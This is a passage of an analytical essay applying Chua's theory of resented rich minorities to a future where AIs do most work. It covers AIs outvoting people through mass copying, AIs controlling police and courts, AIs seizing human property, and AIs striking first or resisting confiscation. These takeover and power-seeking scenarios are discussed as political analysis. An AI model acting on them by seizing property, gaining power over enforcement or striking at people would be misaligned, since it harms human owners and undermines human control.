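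If AIs did get votes, the number of voters would depend on how many copies were made. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that digital minds could have far stronger claims to resources and influence than people do, partly because they could be mass-produced. They see a difficult choice for democracies, which *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* describes as either giving up or modifying democracy, or accepting that people would become a tiny minority of voters.

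If AIs and their copies could vote, they could soon outnumber human voters. In a country with 100 million human voters, split 52 million to 48 million, one AI might receive a vote. If someone then copied every existing AI once a week, there would be about 4.2 million AIs after 22 weeks, enough to reverse the result if they all supported the losing side. After 27 weeks there would be about 134 million, more than the number of human voters.

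The winner in this example may be whoever ordered the copies. AI Frontiers warns that a single company could concentrate power in its own hands by creating huge numbers of voters. Chua's model requires power to pass to a poor majority with its own interests, and a rich company gaining power by creating voters would be closer to a coup by one part of the minority.

A state could make all the copies of an AI share one vote, so that copying an AI added no votes. It would then have to decide how much an AI must differ from its original to count as new, and a developer could easily make millions of slightly different models. Refusing AIs the vote is simpler, and as of 2026 no AI can vote anywhere. The condition is therefore unmet, and would remain so in Filan's world unless people chose to share the vote with AIs or lost the power to refuse it.

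### Politicians who might court AIs

In 2026 politicians have more to gain by opposing AIs' claims than by supporting them. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) defends the state's law by pointing to robot chief executives and to candidates in Wyoming and abroad who tried to run AI systems for office. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of research on such bills, found virtually no organized opposition to them. No party is yet seeking AIs' support, since AIs have no votes or money to offer.

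This could change once AIs had votes or money to offer. In the example above, the side with 48 million human votes has an obvious reason to propose giving AIs the vote if it expects their support. If AIs had savings but no votes, they could still finance campaigns, so politicians would have a reason to court them, as they had with Kenya's Asians.

People who think AIs deserve protection are another possible constituency. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) surveyed the public and people who work on AI and language technology. Of the practitioners, 42 percent strongly rejected the idea that AI models will ever need protections like human rights, 17 percent rejected it more weakly and 21 percent were neutral, which leaves about a fifth who agreed. Supporting protection from harm is very different from supporting the seizure of human property, but a party that promised protection might attract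 AI allies who wanted more.

People who own nothing are the most likely to join AIs against human owners, because they would lose little from a heavy tax on land and shares and could receive part of the revenue. A politician who led such a coalition would divide people by wealth, which would make an attack on rich owners more likely and an attack on people in general less likely.

Demagogues might find AIs hard to persuade. Voters in Glaeser's model believe hateful stories because checking them is not worth the trouble, whereas an AI could check many of them in seconds. In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, reasoning before answering halved the rate at which models adopted a wrong answer from an unlabelled majority, to 6.7 percent. But a politician would not need to persuade millions of copies one at a time if their developer could decide how they all voted. Chua's condition about politicians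 is not met in 2026, and whether it would be met in the imagined world remains uncertain.

### Courts, police and armies

A vote to take property has no effect until somebody enforces it. Zanzibar's Afro-Shirazi Party won most of the votes in 1963 but did not gain power, and Amin expelled Uganda's Asians without having been elected. Whether AIs could take property from human owners would therefore depend on who controlled the police, regardless of who won elections.

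In 2026 people run the courts, the police and the armies, and the law protects human owners from AIs much better than it protects AIs from people. This does not meet Chua's condition that legal limits on the winners are weak.

Filan's world is more worrying because AIs there do almost all the work, which would include enforcing the law. They would keep the land registers, guard the data centres, carry out court orders and probably fight the wars. A constitution that protected human property would depend on AI officials to apply it against other AIs. Chinese shopkeepers in Indonesia depended in the same way on soldiers from the majority, many of whom stood by during the riots of May 1998.

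People could reserve some of these jobs for themselves. A human judge can still decide who owns a building even if machines do everything else. But a human police officer could hardly arrest a network of AIs that moved between computers in seconds, so the judge would need AI officers to enforce the ruling. People might train those officers to be reliably loyal. If they knew how to do that, though, they could train the rest of the workforce the same way, and human property would be in little danger to begin with. Whether legal limits would hold in Filan's world is undecided and may matter more than who wins elections there.

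### Owners who also govern

Most of the minorities in Chua's argument were rich but did not rule. Humans in 2026 both own the economy and govern, so they are closer to Latin America's elites. A government that represents the owners cannot stay in power by letting a crowd take their property.

The scapegoating model therefore applies only in its simplest form, which has a ruling elite, a poor majority and no separate rich minority, so a majority with a grievance has only one target. The elite in Bramoullé and Morault's model then flees instead of paying for peace when μ, the share of wealth that violence destroys, is less than the elite's savings abroad divided by the combined wealth of both groups. In the earlier example, the elite had wealth of 100 and savings abroad of 40, and the majority had wealth of 300, so the threshold was 40/400, or 0.1.

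If people had nowhere to go, they would have no savings abroad, so this threshold would be zero and they would always pay for peace, whatever the price. At a μ of 0.05, human owners with 100 would have to hand over 80 and would keep 20, while an elite with savings abroad would have left. In this model, people who cannot leave keep only as much as a fight would destroy, which here is 5 percent of the combined 400.

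Some damage is likely. Assadi told Filan that much weaker groups, such as insurgents and terrorists, have often inflicted serious losses on the side that defeated them. Filan added that as AIs' possessions become more valuable, it may become easier for people to destroy something valuable, though AIs could also be much better at security.

The same formula gives some support to Assadi's view that people could live safely on a small share. Suppose the AIs' income grows from 300 to 3,000 while people still have 100 and μ is still 0.05. An attack would gain the AIs 100 but destroy 5 percent of the combined 3,100, or 155. The AIs would lose by attacking, so people could keep all of their 100 without paying anything. A shrinking human share makes robbery less worthwhile, as long as a war would still destroy the same proportion of the larger economy. If people could damage only their own property,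 growth would not protect them.

The elite may not stay united either. If a few people controlled the government and the AI companies while others owned only land and shares, the rulers could offer those owners to the AIs to save themselves. That would restore the three groups of the full model, with the ordinary human owner in the place of the Chinese shopkeeper.

### Rentiers with nowhere to go

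Unlike a trading minority, human owners in Filan's world would provide no service that AIs might miss, so they would lack the protection that usefulness gave Muslim merchants in India's medieval ports. Their land, machines and shares would also be much easier to seize than a merchant's contacts.

A new owner also loses less by seizing rental property than by seizing a business. Most of the new owners of Uganda's Asian businesses failed, whereas the buildings that Tanzania nationalized could still house tenants. Similarly, an AI that already managed a factory for human shareholders could run it just as well without them.

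Horowitz thought that hostility to traders comes mainly from business rivals. Rentiers who did no work would be safer than traders in this respect, because no AI would have to displace a human to get a job or open a shop. Rivalry between people and AIs is more likely in the decades before 2100, while both still do some of the same work.

Rich people could emigrate with their movable wealth if AIs gained political power in some countries before others. If AIs gained power everywhere, people would be in a worse position than Uganda's Asians were, because no other country could take them in or argue on their behalf.

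### AIs as the rich outsiders

The comparison can also be reversed, with AIs as the productive outsiders and people as the majority that resents them and has the votes. The table compares the two readings.

| Condition | People as the rich minority, 2026 | People as the rich minority, about 2100 | AIs as the rich minority, 2026 | AIs as the rich minority, about 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The majority sees a small, visible group as outsiders | Undecided | Undecided | Met, except for size | Probably met, except for size |
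| The group dominates the economy and markets widen its lead | Met | Probably unmet | Unmet | Met |
| The majority is poor and sees little gain | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Met for people who own little |
| Power passes to the majority | Unmet | Unmet unless AIs get votes | Met in democracies | Met if only people vote |
| Politicians profit from resentment | Unmet | Undecided | Partly met | Probably met |
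| Legal limits on the winners are weak | Unmet | Undecided | Met | Undecided |

The reverse reading fits better in both periods. Its main weakness in 2026 is that AIs are not rich. They produce a growing amount, but the income belongs to companies and their shareholders, so anger about AI wealth is directed at those owners.

The American bills are not yet the backlash Chua describes, because the motives reported for them do not include resentment of a rich group. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* lists religious belief, fear that companies will blame their AI tools to escape liability, concern for children who use chatbots, and opposition to legal rights for rivers and animals. A sponsor of Ohio's bill has argued that only humans are made in the image of God. But Missouri's proposed ban on AIs owning property resembles the rules that kept Thailand's Chinese out of 27 occupations, and it would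 apply before AIs had any property to confiscate.

By 2100, AIs could be earning wages and taking a growing share of all wealth. They would then fit Chua's definition of market dominance better than human owners do, because open competition would widen their lead. People might resent the AIs' wealth even if they were much richer than today. Chua argues that Indonesia's majority resented the wealth of its Chinese minority even while the majority's own incomes were rising. People who had lost their wages and owned no shares would have the strongest grievance, and they would be able to vote. A politician could win an election by proposing to seize AIs' savings and return the country's wealth to its "true owners".

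The full scapegoating model also fits this reading. A human government could heavily tax a productive group that had no vote, and would find the group as convenient as autocrats found Chinese and Lebanese businessmen. In a recession, the government could blame the group for unemployment and let voters take what it owned.

That plan would work only if the AIs did not resist. In the model, the rich minority cannot resist, which was roughly true of Indonesia's Chinese and Uganda's Asians, but AIs that ran the power stations, the banks and much of the police force could do so very effectively. Salib and Goldstein fear that AIs without legal protection already have a reason to strike first, and a confiscation would give them another. If human voters had once taken AIs' savings by law, that precedent would also give AIs that later controlled the courts or the police little reason to think that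 property was safe from whoever held power.
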